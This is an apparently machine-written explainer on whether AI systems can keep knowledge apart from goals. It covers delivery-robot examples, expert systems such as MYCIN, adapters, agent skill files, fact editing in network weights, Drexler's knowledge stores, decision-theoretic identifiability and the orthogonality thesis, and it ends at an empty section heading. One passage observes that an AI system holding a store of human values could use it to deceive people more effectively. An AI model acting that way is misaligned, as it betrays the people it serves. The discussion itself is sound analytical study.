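# Modular AI systems with separable knowledge and goals

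## What is a modular AI system?

A modular AI system is made of distinct parts, each with its own job, with connections limited enough that changing one part leaves the others mostly unchanged. Ordinary software is usually built this way. The AI systems that most people use in 2026 are modular only in the components around a large central neural network. Developers trained that network as a whole, and it has no marked boundary between what it has learned about the world and what it tends to pursue.

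AI researchers have long wanted to draw such a boundary. The expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s kept their written rules apart from the program that reasoned with them. More recently, some alignment researchers, who work on getting AI systems to pursue what people intend, have hoped that a goal kept in its own component would be easier to inspect and correct. Eric Drexler has proposed building advanced AI out of many bounded services for related reasons. Whether any of these approaches can work depends on what "separate" means, and people use the word loosely.

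### A delivery robot

A robot that carries parcels around a hospital might have a map of the corridors and lifts, a route planner, and a destination, such as the pharmacy on the third floor. If the destination changes to the laboratory, the robot can still use the same map. A second robot can also use a copy of the map, provided it can read the file.

Each of these parts is a *module*, which is a part of a system that has an identifiable function and connects to the other parts through a limited interface. The *interface* is the form in which modules pass information to each other. Here the planner receives a room number from the destination and a list of junctions and corridor lengths from the map, and it sends a list of turns to the wheels. The modules exchange nothing else, so although the software that drew the map from laser scans may be complex, the planner never handles the scans.

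The map is a *knowledge module*, which holds information about the world or a subject and which people can change without rebuilding the rest of the system. When the hospital closes a corridor, a technician deletes one line of the map and doesn't change the planner. The destination is a very simple *goal module*, which determines which outcomes the system pursues. The *planner* takes a situation and a goal and returns actions. A *world model* predicts what will happen, including what would follow from an action. A map alone is not quite a world model, because it predicts nothing. Combining it with a rule of motion, such as "driving east from junction 12 for forty seconds ends at junction 13", makes a world model. Much knowledge is not part of a world model. For example, a list of which doctor works in which room doesn't predict the robot's movements.

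A little notation shows how the parts fit. Let s stand for the robot's present situation and a for a sequence of actions. The world model W turns the two into a predicted result, W(s, a). The goal module G gives every result a score: 1 if the parcel has reached the pharmacy, 0 if it hasn't. The planner looks for the sequence a* with the highest score:

a* = argmax over a of G(W(s, a))

G and W have separate places in the formula, so anyone can replace one and keep the other. Even in this toy example, though, the separation is incomplete. Every route that reaches the pharmacy scores 1, including the long way round, and in most robots the planner breaks the tie by choosing the shortest. That preference is part of what the robot pursues, yet it sits outside the goal module. A night manager who wanted the robot to keep away from the wards after ten o'clock would find no setting for that in the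 destination field.

### Three tests of separation

Sun and Guyon (2023), in *Modularity in Deep Learning*, a survey of the field, found no universally agreed definition of modularity. They listed instead the properties that different disciplines attach to the word, among them autonomy, functional specialisation, reusability, combinability and replaceability. A part can have some of these and lack others. For knowledge and goals it helps to keep three questions apart:

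- *Identification*: can someone point to the part and state what it does?
- *Removal*: can someone take it out without damage to the rest?
- *Reuse*: does it work in another task or another system?

The removal test checks whether the other parts keep their own functions, even though the system as a whole can do less. A robot without a map delivers no parcels, but its wheels still turn, and its planner still plans when an engineer gives it a different map. Researchers run the same test on neural networks by *ablation*, which means switching off or deleting part of a network and measuring what the rest can still do.

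A part can pass one test and still fail the next. Suppose that the robot's programmers, to save memory, stored battery figures for each corridor in the map file, and that the charging routine reads them from there. The map passes the identification test, because anyone can open the file and point to it. But it fails the removal test, because the charging routine needs those figures, and without them the robot eventually runs out of power. Now suppose that the programmers move the battery figures out of the map file, but that the map gives distances in turns of this particular robot's wheels. Deleting the map now harms no other part, so it passes the removal test. It still fails the reuse test, because a robot with bigger wheels would travel too far on each turn and collide at the first corner.

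Some attempts at the far end of this range have succeeded. Sun and Guyon describe how researchers split a network that sorts inputs into many classes into smaller modules, each of which recognises one class. They could then recombine the modules into a new classifier without retraining. Classification is easier to split up because the task already comes in pieces, whereas it is much less obvious what the pieces of a goal would be.

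### Weak links and hidden decisions

Two older works supply most of the theory behind modular systems. One is Simon (1962), *The Architecture of Complexity*, which argued that complex systems in nature and society mostly consist of subsystems within subsystems. Simon explained why with a parable about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, who build watches of a thousand parts each and are often interrupted by telephone calls. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch, it falls to pieces. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger one, and joins ten of the larger ones into a watch, so an interruption loses him only the assembly he is working on. If the chance of an interruption is one in a hundred for each part added, Tempus completes a watch in about 44 of every million attempts (0.99 to the power 1,000), while Hora completes any given subassembly nine times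 in ten (0.99 to the power 10). Although Hora must complete 111 assemblies per watch and Tempus only one, Simon estimated that Tempus takes about four thousand times as long. Simon concluded that complex things arise far faster when stable intermediate parts exist, but he did not want the figure taken seriously as a measure of biological evolution.

On Simon's account, the strength of the links determines what counts as a part. He gave the example of a building with perfectly insulated outer walls, good but imperfect insulation between rooms, and flimsy partitions dividing each room into cubicles. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, the cubicles within each room nearly even out after a few hours, while the rooms still differ. After several days the whole building is at one temperature. In a table of the rates r_ij at which heat flows from cubicle i to cubicle j per degree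 of difference, the large numbers are in square blocks along the diagonal, one block for each room, and no number outside the blocks is larger than some small number ε. Simon called such a system *nearly decomposable*. Each part behaves almost independently of the others in the short run and depends on them only in an aggregate way in the long run, so that one thermometer per room is enough to follow the entire building.

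The robot's planner depends on the map in this aggregate way, since it uses the length of a corridor and not the ten thousand laser readings behind it. But near-decomposability is a matter of degree, and how many systems qualify depends on how small ε has to be. Simon thought that such systems were a tiny fraction of all imaginable systems, yet very common in the world. He added that complex systems without this structure might largely escape human observation and understanding. His remark also applies to the search for modules in a trained network, where the modular parts will be the easiest to notice.

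Simon measured the amount of interaction between parts, while Parnas (1972), in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, focused on what passes through the interface. His example is a small program that produces every rotation of each line of a text ("map of hospital", "of hospital map", "hospital map of") and prints them all in alphabetical order. Parnas thought most programmers would write one module for each step, to read the lines, rotate them, sort them and print them. In that version every module works directly on the same tables in memory, so a later change to how the characters are stored requires changing every module.

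Parnas proposed instead to list the design decisions most likely to change and give each one a module that hides it from the other modules. Only one module stores the lines. The others call a function to get a character and have no access to how the line is stored, so a change of storage affects only one module. This is *information hiding*, and its rule is that an interface should reveal as little as possible about what lies behind it. Parnas found that he had broken this rule. His rotation module guaranteed a particular order for the rotations, which no other module needed, and the guarantee ruled out a good design that would have produced them already sorted.

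He also distinguished clean interfaces from a hierarchy in which lower modules never depend on higher ones. The two are easily confused, but a system can have one without the other. A hierarchy lets people remove the upper levels and build something new on the lower ones. The hospital map is reusable partly because it doesn't depend on the planner. If the map file called the planner to fill in missing distances, nobody could reuse the map without the planner, however clean the interface.

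Parnas also pointed out that his two designs might produce the same program once assembled. The designs would then differ in the documents people use to understand and change the program, and in an efficient version the final code might not show clear boundaries between modules. This does little harm in ordinary software, because the documents survive. It matters more for AI, because a neural network that acquired its structure in training comes with no such documents, and researchers have only the running version.

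### The parts of an agent

Neither Simon nor Parnas divided a system into knowledge and goals. *Decomposing Agency*, an essay that Owen Cotton-Barratt and co-authors posted in July 2024 on LessWrong, a forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk, does roughly that. An agent, in the informal sense the essay starts from, is anything whose behaviour people predict more easily by treating it as having beliefs and desires. The essay lists four features that one would expect an agent to have, and illustrates them with a cup of tea:

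| Component | In the essay's example | In the delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | wanting a cup of tea | the destination |
| Situational awareness | knowing where the kettle is and what tea-making takes | the map and the robot's current position |
| Planning capacity | working out that one should go downstairs and put the kettle on | the route planner |
| Implementation capacity | hands and legs | wheels and a parcel tray |

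People already divide these components among themselves. Someone who consults a coach keeps the goal, the knowledge of the situation and the ability to act, and gets only the planning from the coach. The coach works from the client's description of the situation, so that description is an interface, and it can leave something out. A more extreme case is a doctor who treats a patient in a coma according to the patient's wishes, where the patient supplies only the goal and the doctor supplies the rest.

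According to the essay, the four features might exist in an "intertwined mess" in a unitary agent, one that is practically a single indivisible thing. They are still *potentially separable*, in the sense that some possible agent keeps them cleanly apart, but this is a much weaker property than being separable in the system at hand. For example, a taxi driver with thirty years on the same streets has knowledge that a map could hold, but nobody can extract it from her head. The hospital robot shows that a navigator with a detachable map can exist, but it is no evidence that the taxi driver or a given neural network has one.

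A commenter on the essay raised a different difficulty. Some knowledge suits some goals better than others, and a capable agent plans how to improve its own knowledge, so what it learns depends on its goals. The hospital robot avoids this problem because someone else drew its map. A robot that surveyed the building itself would have to choose which corridors to measure first, and the sensible choice would depend on where it delivers parcels. After a year of pharmacy deliveries, its map would be excellent around the pharmacy and sketchy in the laundry. The commenter concluded that components people mix and match freely should work less well than components that have adapted to each other, but said it was hard to tell how much less. This seems right, and is a reason to treat reuse as a matter of degree.

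### Modules in neural networks

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Its *weights* are the stored numbers that set how strongly each unit in the chain affects the next ones. Training adjusts the weights in many small steps to improve the network's outputs, and after that they normally stay fixed. The *activations* are the numbers the network computes while turning a particular input into an output, so they differ with every input. Roughly speaking, lasting knowledge has to be stored in the weights, like the robot's map in its file, while the activations are more like the robot's current position.

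Developers usually train a large model on a vast amount of raw data, then train it further on a smaller set of examples for some purpose, a stage called *fine-tuning*. Standard fine-tuning can change every weight, so the new skill isn't stored in a separate part of the model. The survey *Modular Deep Learning* (Pfeiffer, Ruder and colleagues, 2023) explains that training signals from different tasks can interfere with one another, and that new training can erase what the network learned before.

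An *adapter* is a small set of added weights that developers train for one purpose while leaving the original weights fixed. They can store it separately and attach or detach it at will. The most common kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), adds the product of two thin tables of numbers to a much larger table of weights. For a table with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, which holds nearly 17 million numbers, LoRA can train one table of 4,096 by 8 and another of 8 by 4,096. Together these hold 65,536 numbers, about 0.4 per cent as many as the original table.

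In a *mixture of experts*, the division is inside the main network. Some layers contain many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a small trained component called a router sends each piece of input, roughly a word, to a few of them. This lets the network grow very large while each word passes through only a fraction of it. Training determines what each expert handles, which, despite the name, need not match any subject a person would recognise.

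Adapters and experts are examples of *architectural modularity*, in which designers build the modules in. In *emergent modularity*, modules form within a single network during training without anyone designing them. The network's weights must form groups with strong links within them and weak links between them, like Simon's rooms, and the groups must also correspond to particular functions. A network can meet either condition without the other. Designers can also combine the two kinds of modularity by setting aside a module for training to fill. For example, *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) confines hazardous knowledge to parts of a language model that an operator can switch off.

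In a system with architectural modularity, the design shows where each module is, but not always what it learned to do. With emergent modularity, researchers have to find the modules first, and finding one is little evidence that the network reuses it. Pfeiffer and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Csordás and colleagues, which located sub-networks inside ordinary trained networks and found that the networks tended not to reuse them for similar sub-tasks or combine them into more complex functions.

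The most familiar architecturally modular systems today are AI agents built on language models. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) describes their usual design as a trained model connected to a runtime, which is ordinary engineered software. The runtime assembles a text containing the user's goal, the available tools and the results so far. The model replies with a proposed action, the runtime carries it out and appends the result, and the cycle repeats until a stopping rule applies. The runtime also contains the permissions, the stored memory and the stopping rule. Everything passes between the model and the runtime as text or structured data, so developers can log and restrict it.

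The interface is narrow, but it hides less than Parnas recommended. According to the paper, seemingly superficial changes to the format of the prompt or stored memory can materially alter an agent's behaviour even when the task stays the same. The boundary also doesn't fully separate knowledge from goals. The user's goal comes from outside the model, as a line of text that anyone can rewrite, but the model's knowledge of the world, its planning skill and any leanings it picked up in training all share one set of weights.

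## Can knowledge be stored apart from reasoning?

The expert systems of the 1970s were a deliberate attempt to store knowledge apart from reasoning. MYCIN, which a team at Stanford University built to advise doctors on antibiotics, had two main parts. Its *knowledge base* held what infectious-disease specialists had told the team, and its *inference engine* applied that knowledge to a patient. In *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, MYCIN's builders claimed that no earlier AI program had kept so much specialised knowledge so clearly separate from the procedures for reasoning with it.

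### MYCIN, EMYCIN and PUFF

MYCIN's knowledge consisted mostly of if-then rules. Shortliffe (1976), in *Details of the Consultation System*, gives a typical one: if an organism has not been identified with certainty, but is rod-shaped, grows in oxygen and is gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test), then there is strong evidence (0.8 on a scale from −1 to 1) that it belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes many gut bacteria.

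The engine worked backwards from a question. To find the class of an organism, it collected every rule that concluded something about class and tried to establish each rule's conditions. This led to further rules, and when it reached a fact that only the doctor could supply, the program displayed a question. No fixed tree linked the rules, so a specialist could add a rule without rearranging the others. The collection grew from 200 rules in 1975 to almost 500 by 1978.

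*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) compared MYCIN's prescriptions for ten difficult meningitis cases with those of five Stanford specialists and several other prescribers. Eight outside experts rated the prescriptions without knowing that a program had written some of them. They judged 65 per cent of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable, against an average of 55.5 per cent for the specialists. Ten cases make a small sample, but storing knowledge apart from reasoning evidently didn't prevent the program from giving good advice.

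In 1974 Bill van Melle, a member of the group, tested whether the engine would work without its medical knowledge by replacing the medical rules with fifteen rules about car horns from a Pontiac service manual. *Use of the MYCIN Inference Engine* describes the trial as support for the team's claim, but an easy test of it, because the horn rules involved no uncertainty and left much of MYCIN's machinery unused. The trial also showed that some medical knowledge had got into the engine through shortcuts in the code, which in places used the word "organism" to mean "cause".

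Van Melle's cleaned-up engine became EMYCIN, short for "essential MYCIN", and other teams added their own rules. One result was PUFF, which interpreted breathing tests at a San Francisco hospital. In *PUFF*, Aikins, Kunz and colleagues (1983) describe the system as EMYCIN plus 64 rules about lung disease. After tuning PUFF on 107 old cases, the team stopped changing it and tested it on 144 new ones. Its diagnoses agreed with those of the physician who had supplied the rules in 96 per cent of cases, and with those of an outside physician in 89 per cent. The two physicians agreed with each other in 92 per cent. The team counted diagnoses as agreeing if they were within one degree of severity, except that "normal" and "mild" never counted as agreeing.

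But the program in that test was no longer EMYCIN plus rules. To run PUFF on the hospital's own computer, the programmers had translated the rules into ordinary BASIC procedures, and they eventually extended this version to 400 rules. The BASIC version interpreted more than 4,000 cases, but changes made in one version were sometimes hard to make in the other. So the separation had mattered most while people were building and correcting the system, much as Parnas would have expected. Even then it was imperfect, because Aikins and colleagues report that changing one rule sometimes unexpectedly altered the behaviour of others.

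### The interaction problem

PUFF combined new knowledge with an existing reasoner. William Clancey tried the reverse, giving MYCIN's rules to a different program, GUIDON, designed to teach medical students. In *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (1981), he describes his surprise at how little the rules could help a student.

Some MYCIN rules contain a pair of conditions like "the patient is over 17, and the patient is an alcoholic". Their order makes no logical difference to the rule's conclusions, but MYCIN checked conditions in the order written and abandoned a rule when one failed. Putting age first therefore kept it from asking doctors whether a three-year-old was an alcoholic. The order would hardly matter in a program like the hospital version of PUFF, which read all its test results from a file. A student would also need to know why age comes first, but the rule doesn't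 include the reason.

Other rules in MYCIN left out the medical reasons behind them. One bars prescribing tetracycline to children under eight. The reason is that the drug settles in growing bones and permanently discolours the teeth, but MYCIN could prescribe correctly without that explanation, so nobody had written it down. A teacher needs it, and so does a doctor deciding whether an unusual case justifies breaking the rule.

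*Generic Tasks for Knowledge-Based Reasoning* (Bylander and Chandrasekaran, 1987) states the objection in general form as the *interaction problem*: how people write knowledge down depends on the task they have in mind and on the inference method that will use it. If that is right, a knowledge base always reflects both its subject and the requirements of the program it was written for. Chandrasekaran responded by looking for larger reusable building blocks, each combining one type of problem with a suitable reasoning method and the form of knowledge that method requires.

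EMYCIN's successes are compatible with this, because the systems built with it all used the same engine for roughly the same kind of consultation. They show that people can replace the knowledge while keeping the reasoner fixed. Moving the same knowledge to a new kind of reasoner is harder, but reuse between AI systems usually requires it.

### Text as a knowledge module

Language models ease the problem considerably because they can read explanations written for people. A model that reads the tetracycline rule was probably trained on the facts about teeth, so it can fill in what the author omitted.

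The simplest way to use this ability is *retrieval*. A program stores documents outside the network, splits them into passages, and computes an *embedding* for each passage, a list of numbers that is similar for passages on similar subjects. When a user asks a question, the program finds the passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's and adds them to the text that the model reads. Correcting a document can change the next answer without retraining. Deleting a document may not remove a fact from the model's answers, since the model may have learned the same fact in training.

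Agents built on language models also load *skills*, which are folders containing a text file of instructions for some kind of work, often with scripts and templates. The agent opens the folder when a task requires it. A hospital might write a skill for drafting discharge letters. *SkillsBench* (2026) tested agents on the same 87 tasks with and without skills that people had selected. Across 18 combinations of a model and the software that runs it, the average pass rate rose from 33.9 per cent without the skills to 50.5 per cent with them.

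Every combination improved with the skill files, so the files carried over between models. The gains ranged from 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points, and smaller models with skills could match larger ones without them.

Agents that draw on stored knowledge also have to choose the right file. *SkillsBench* supplied suitable skills, whereas *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) made agents find them in a large collection. The gains shrank as conditions became more realistic, partly because agents failed to open files that would have helped and partly because the files they did find were noisy or lacked details the task needed. On a general benchmark for which nobody had prepared skills, searching the collection and then refining the results still raised the pass rate of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026, from 57.7 to 65.5 per cent.

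How an author writes a skill also matters, which is a milder form of the interaction problem. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on agent skills, reports an earlier round of SkillsBench with seven combinations of agent and model. Moderately long, focused skills raised pass rates by 18.8 points, but exhaustive documentation lowered them by 2.9. Skills that the models wrote for themselves lowered the average by 1.3 points. A more complete record of a subject can evidently be a worse module, at least for a model that has to read the whole file while working on a task.

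Hong (2026), in *From Anatomy to Smells*, gathered advice on writing skill files from 29 sources and found that over 99 per cent of real files broke at least one recommendation. Their writers rarely fixed the faults later. The study counted breaches of advice rather than failed tasks, so it is weak evidence that the files work badly, but it suggests that they will be tedious to maintain.

There is a further complication for anyone who wants knowledge kept apart from goals. *A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale* (2026) tested 500 published skills on 19 combinations of agent and model, and found that skills particularly affected how closely a model followed the workflows and conventions written in them. A file on discharge letters can contain facts about the hospital's forms, but it can equally contain an instruction to keep every letter under a page, and that is a small piece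 of a goal. The agent receives both as text, with nothing in the format to mark which is which. (Combining several skills brings risks of its own, which belong with the safety of modular systems.)

### Finding and editing a fact in the weights

Text files do not change what the model learned in training. Researchers have tried to edit that knowledge too, by finding where a network stores a single fact and changing the weights there.

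*Causal tracing* is the best-known way to look for where a model stores a fact. A researcher gives the model a sentence such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and records its activations as it produces "Paris". The researcher then adds random noise to the numbers that represent "Eiffel Tower", so that the model gets the answer wrong, and restores the original activations one place at a time. If restoring them at a certain layer brings "Paris" back, that layer seems to carry the fact. Editing methods such as ROME then alter the weights of a chosen layer so that the model answers "Rome" instead of "Paris". A related method, MEMIT, spreads the change over several layers.

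*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) found almost no support for the natural assumption that an edit would work best where tracing had found the fact. The researchers first predicted the success of each edit from the choice of layer alone, then added the tracing result for that fact and layer. This explained at most another 3.2 per cent of the variance in success. Editing five layers at once didn't strengthen the link between tracing results and editing success. The link was strongest, at about 3 per cent, when researchers fine-tuned the model to give the correct answer even with the subject's name scrambled, a task that copies the conditions of the tracing experiment.

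A possible explanation is that tracing shows where information passes on its way to an answer, while an edit works wherever it can override that answer. A hospital could redirect a parcel by changing the order form or relabelling the trolley, but if the new label worked, that wouldn't prove the trolley had stored the address. In terms of the three tests, locating a fact gives little guidance about where to replace it.

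A successful edit may also change less than it appears to. If the Eiffel Tower were in Rome, visitors would take a different train to reach it, and it would be in a different mayor's city. Someone correcting a database can use rules to update these related facts, but changing one of a network's answers doesn't guarantee that its related answers will change too.

More recent work has tended to create a new location for knowledge instead of searching for an existing one. *Skill-to-LoRA* (2026) turns the instructions in a skill file into demonstrations of the work, trains a LoRA adapter on them, and attaches the adapter in place of the text, so the agent no longer has to read the same instructions every time. The adapter is easy to find and detach, but people can't read or correct it line by line as they could the file, and it is tailored to the model it was trained for. The experiment used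 one skill per task, so it did not test whether several adapters would work together. Developers can go further and train knowledge of a whole subject into removable weights while the main model is training.

### Drexler's shared knowledge stores

Eric Drexler proposed storing knowledge in a form between readable text and opaque weights. In *Language for Intelligent Machines* (2021), he argued that capable machines should be able to read and also write things worth keeping, as people do when they add to a literature. He didn't want them to write in ordinary language. His longer report, *QNRs*, calls it a poor medium for neural networks because its grammar is limited and its words are fixed symbols that training can't adjust in small steps.

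His alternative is the *quasilinguistic neural representation*, or QNR, which replaces words with embeddings and sentence structure with a graph of labelled links. An entry on a skin disease might link the disease to its causes and treatments, much as a textbook does. It would represent the rash with an embedding computed from photographs instead of the words "a scaly red rash", and the embedding could carry detail that would take paragraphs to describe. Many AI systems could search the store and add to it.

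Drexler's safety claims depend on people being able to see and change what is in the store. In his post *QNR prospects are important for AI alignment research*, he expects future systems to keep descriptions of the world and of human values in this form. People could at least partly understand the entries, and correcting a mistaken one would correct it for every system that relies on it.

The proposal faces serious obstacles. It would need a dependable way to turn existing documents into graphs of embeddings. The meaning of an embedding also shifts when developers retrain the network that produces it, so an entry written this year might have a slightly different meaning in next year's system. This is the interaction problem again, and people would find it hard to notice in embeddings. An embedding is also a long list of numbers, so people may be able to read the links around it but not the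 content that matters. Skill files avoid these problems by staying in plain language, but they lack the expressiveness that Drexler wanted.

Drexler accepts that systems will still need opaque neural representations outside the store to act skilfully and converse fluently, so an inspector could read every entry and still not know what a system had learned elsewhere. He also includes human values in the store. An entry stating that patients want to be told the truth is knowledge about people, which a system could use to predict their behaviour accurately and deceive them more effectively. The entry would guide the system's conduct only if some other part gave the system a reason to act on it.

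## Can a goal be separated from knowledge in principle?

Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice, gives knowledge and goals separate places from the start. In its standard formula, a chooser works out the *expected utility* of each option a:

EU(a) = sum over s of P(s) × U(a, s)

Here s stands for a possible state of the world, such as rain or dry weather. P(s) is the probability the chooser gives to that state, and U(a, s) measures how much the chooser wants the outcome of option a in that state. The chooser takes the option with the highest total. P represents the chooser's beliefs about the world and U represents its goal. On paper, each is as easy to replace as the delivery robot's world model or goal module.

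The formula shows how to build a chooser from P and U, but it doesn't follow that anyone can recover P and U from a finished chooser. Someone who sees only the choices may find that several different pairs of P and U explain them equally well.

### The same choices from different beliefs

Suppose a market trader decides each evening whether to load umbrellas or sunglasses for the next day. Umbrellas have a utility of 10 for her if it rains and 0 if it stays dry. Sunglasses have a utility of 0 if it rains and 6 if it stays dry. She thinks rain and dry weather are equally likely, so umbrellas have an expected utility of 5 and sunglasses 3, and she loads the umbrellas.

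A second trader thinks that rain has a probability of only 0.2. But success on a rainy day matters 2.5 times as much to him as to her, and success on a dry day only 0.625 times as much:

| | Value in rain | Value in dry weather | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trader (0.5 rain, 0.5 dry): umbrellas | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| First trader: sunglasses | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| Second trader (0.2 rain, 0.8 dry): umbrellas | 25 | 0 | 5 |
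| Second trader: sunglasses | 0 | 3.75 | 3 |

The two will also agree about any other stock, because the multipliers are the ratios of the old probabilities to the new ones (0.5/0.2 and 0.5/0.8) and exactly cancel the change in belief. *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* (Baccelli, 2019) explains that the same method works for any other set of probabilities Q, provided that none of them is zero, because multiplying each utility by P(s)/Q(s) leaves every expected utility unchanged.

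The second trader's utility is *state-dependent*, meaning that a payoff's value depends on the state in which it arrives. This need not be strange. Baccelli gives an example in which the exchange rate between two currencies depends on an uncertain event. From the same choices, someone who counts the payoffs in one currency infers that the chooser gives the event a probability of 1/2, while someone who counts in the other infers 1/3.

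Leonard Savage's 1954 theory, the best known in the field, seemed to solve this problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes how Savage distinguished states, which people have beliefs about, from outcomes, which they desire. An option assigns an outcome to every state. Savage proved that if a person's preferences among options obey certain axioms, a single probability function represents her beliefs and a utility function represents her desires. The utility function is unique except for the choice of zero point and unit.

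One axiom, State Neutrality, requires that learning the state doesn't change how an agent ranks the outcomes. The second trader satisfies it, since he prefers more money to less in any weather. The axiom constrains only the order of his preferences, so he can still care more about money on a rainy day. Savage's probabilities are therefore unique only if the observer also assumes that utility is the same in every state. *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* calls this assumption a convention that no choice could refute.

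An observer can get more evidence when choosers can influence which state occurs, a situation decision theorists call *moral hazard*. Suppose the first trader could seed the clouds and raise the chance of rain from 0.5 to 0.6. Umbrellas would now be worth 6 to her and sunglasses 2.4. To match those values with the second trader's utilities, rain would need a probability of 0.24 and dry weather 0.64. These don't add up to 1, so an observer could rule out those utilities. But this works only if seeding the clouds doesn't change the utilities, and few choosers can influence the weather. Baccelli argues that there is another solution, although it requires choosers who depart from expected utility. An observer could also ask people what they believe, but would then no longer be inferring beliefs from choices alone.

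### Jeffrey and Bolker

Savage kept the objects of belief and desire separate, but *Values and consequences in economics and quantum mechanics* notes that in Richard Jeffrey's theory, probability and desirability apply to the same possible worlds. Jeffrey's theory also assigns probabilities to the chooser's own actions.

Bolker (1967), in *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability*, gave existence and uniqueness theorems for the theory. The uniqueness result is weaker than Savage's. *An Existence Theorem for The Logic of Decision* describes one case in which the probabilities are unique and another in which a family of transformations changes both probabilities and desirabilities without changing any preference.

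The LessWrong post *Probability is real and value is complex* makes the reason fairly easy to see. Let P(E) be the probability of an event E, V(E) its desirability, and Q(E) = P(E)V(E). If two events can't both happen, the P of "one or the other" is the sum of their Ps, and Q adds in the same way. The preferences therefore don't rule out mixing some of Q into P. For example, let the new probability be P + cQ for a small number c, and leave Q unchanged. The new desirability is then V/(1 + cV). As long as 1 + cV stays positive, this increases with V, so every event keeps its rank.

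The post's example is a traveller at a fork. In Left World the left path leads to a golden city and the right path to bandits. In Right World the right path leads to a pleasant village and the left path to a swamp. With c = 0.5, the figures change as follows:

| Event | Old probability | Old desirability | New probability | New desirability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left path in Left World (city) | 0.25 | 1 | 0.375 | 0.67 |
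| Right path in Left World (bandits) | 0.25 | −1 | 0.125 | −2 |
| Left path in Right World (swamp) | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.1875 | −0.67 |
| Right path in Right World (village) | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.3125 | 0.4 |
| Left path overall | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5625 | 0.22 |
| Right path overall | 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.4375 | −0.29 |

The traveller goes left under both sets of figures. Under the old figures, the choice of path gave no information about the world, and the city and the bandits were equally likely. Under the new ones, going left raises the probability of Left World from a half to two-thirds, and the city is three times as likely as the bandits. Some change in the order of likelihood is unavoidable. Steele and Stefánsson (2025), in *Notes to Decision Theory*, cite a proof that, on the infinite domains this theory uses, two probability functions that order all propositions alike must be identical. So if preferences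 leave the probabilities open, they also leave open which of two things the chooser thinks more likely.

One commenter objected that the rules of probability can be derived from consistency conditions on beliefs, without mentioning preferences. That seems right, and it means that probability and utility are distinct ideas, but it is difficult to recover them from preferences.

### Inferring what someone wants

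So far the chooser has always picked the action that best achieves their goal. Real people make mistakes, so an observer has to decide which of their actions were mistakes. Suppose a hospital porter carries samples to the laboratory but often stops at the vending machine on the way. He may want to get a snack as well as deliver the samples, or he may want only to deliver them and be easily distracted.

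Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, studied the easiest version of this problem. Their observer already knows how the world works and knows the person's complete *policy* π, the rule that gives his action in every situation, so watching him for longer can't help. The observer wants to split the policy into a reward function R, which scores actions in each situation, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy and contains all of the person's skill and bias. The pair fits if p(R) = π.

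Unfortunately, many pairs fit:

- A mostly sensible planner p with the reward R. The porter wants the samples delivered and is sometimes distracted.
- The anti-rational planner −p with the reward −R. The porter wants the samples never to arrive, and chooses his actions as though he wanted the opposite. The two reversals cancel.
- A planner that ignores its input, with a reward of zero everywhere. The porter wants nothing and walks his rounds out of habit.

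Another pair combines a planner that looks only one step ahead with a reward of 1 for whatever the porter actually does, so that he wants each step for its own sake. Any reward function can be paired with some planner to match the porter's behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann show that, without further assumptions, a machine trying to help the porter can't rule out a large failure. Whatever it does, its shortfall under some candidate reward is at least half of the worst possible.

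When several explanations fit, scientists usually prefer the simplest. The paper measures simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Any pair that fits can be run to produce the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. The habit explanation needs only the policy and a line or two of code that ignores the reward and runs the policy, so it is close to the simplest possible. The anti-rational explanation adds two minus signs to the sensible one, so the two are about equally simple, although they imply opposite ways of helping.

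The sensible explanation is probably longer than the habit explanation, because it has to include which of the porter's actions are lapses and how bad they are, information that the policy alone doesn't contain. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced what they would pay for goods. A full account of that bias would have to explain why it seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. This part of their argument is a conjecture supported by examples, because a proof would need an exact definition of a reasonable explanation. The whole argument also assumes a reasonable programming language, since an artificial one could give the correct pair a one-character name.

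A *normative assumption* would help. This is an assumption about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational, and observation alone can't supply it. One example is that people choose better options more often than worse ones, which rules out the anti-rational porter. Taken strictly, this assumption treats all mistakes as random, but people's mistakes are often systematic. Armstrong and Mindermann point to a more flexible attempt that starts with a planner of this kind and lets it adapt to the errors in the data. They also think people must already share some normative assumptions, because people routinely judge one another's motives and often agree.

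### The orthogonality thesis

Discussions of AI risk often cite the *orthogonality thesis*, which *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) states as follows: "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." Bostrom adds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. By intelligence he means roughly skill at prediction, planning and means-end reasoning. He allows for some exceptions, such as a system too simple to hold a complicated goal, or an intelligent one that urgently wants to become stupid.

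The thesis is about the range of possible agents and doesn't imply that any one of them keeps its goal in a separate part. For example, two hospital robots could have no map or destination field, only a fixed response to every junction. One robot's responses lead it to the pharmacy and the other's lead it to the laundry. They are equally skilful and pursue different goals, as the thesis allows, yet neither contains a goal module. Bostrom also allows for minds so alien that they have no clear counterparts to beliefs and desires. In a footnote, he adds that the thesis concerns logical possibility and doesn't imply that giving a superintelligent system a chosen goal would be easy in practice.

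### What separation costs

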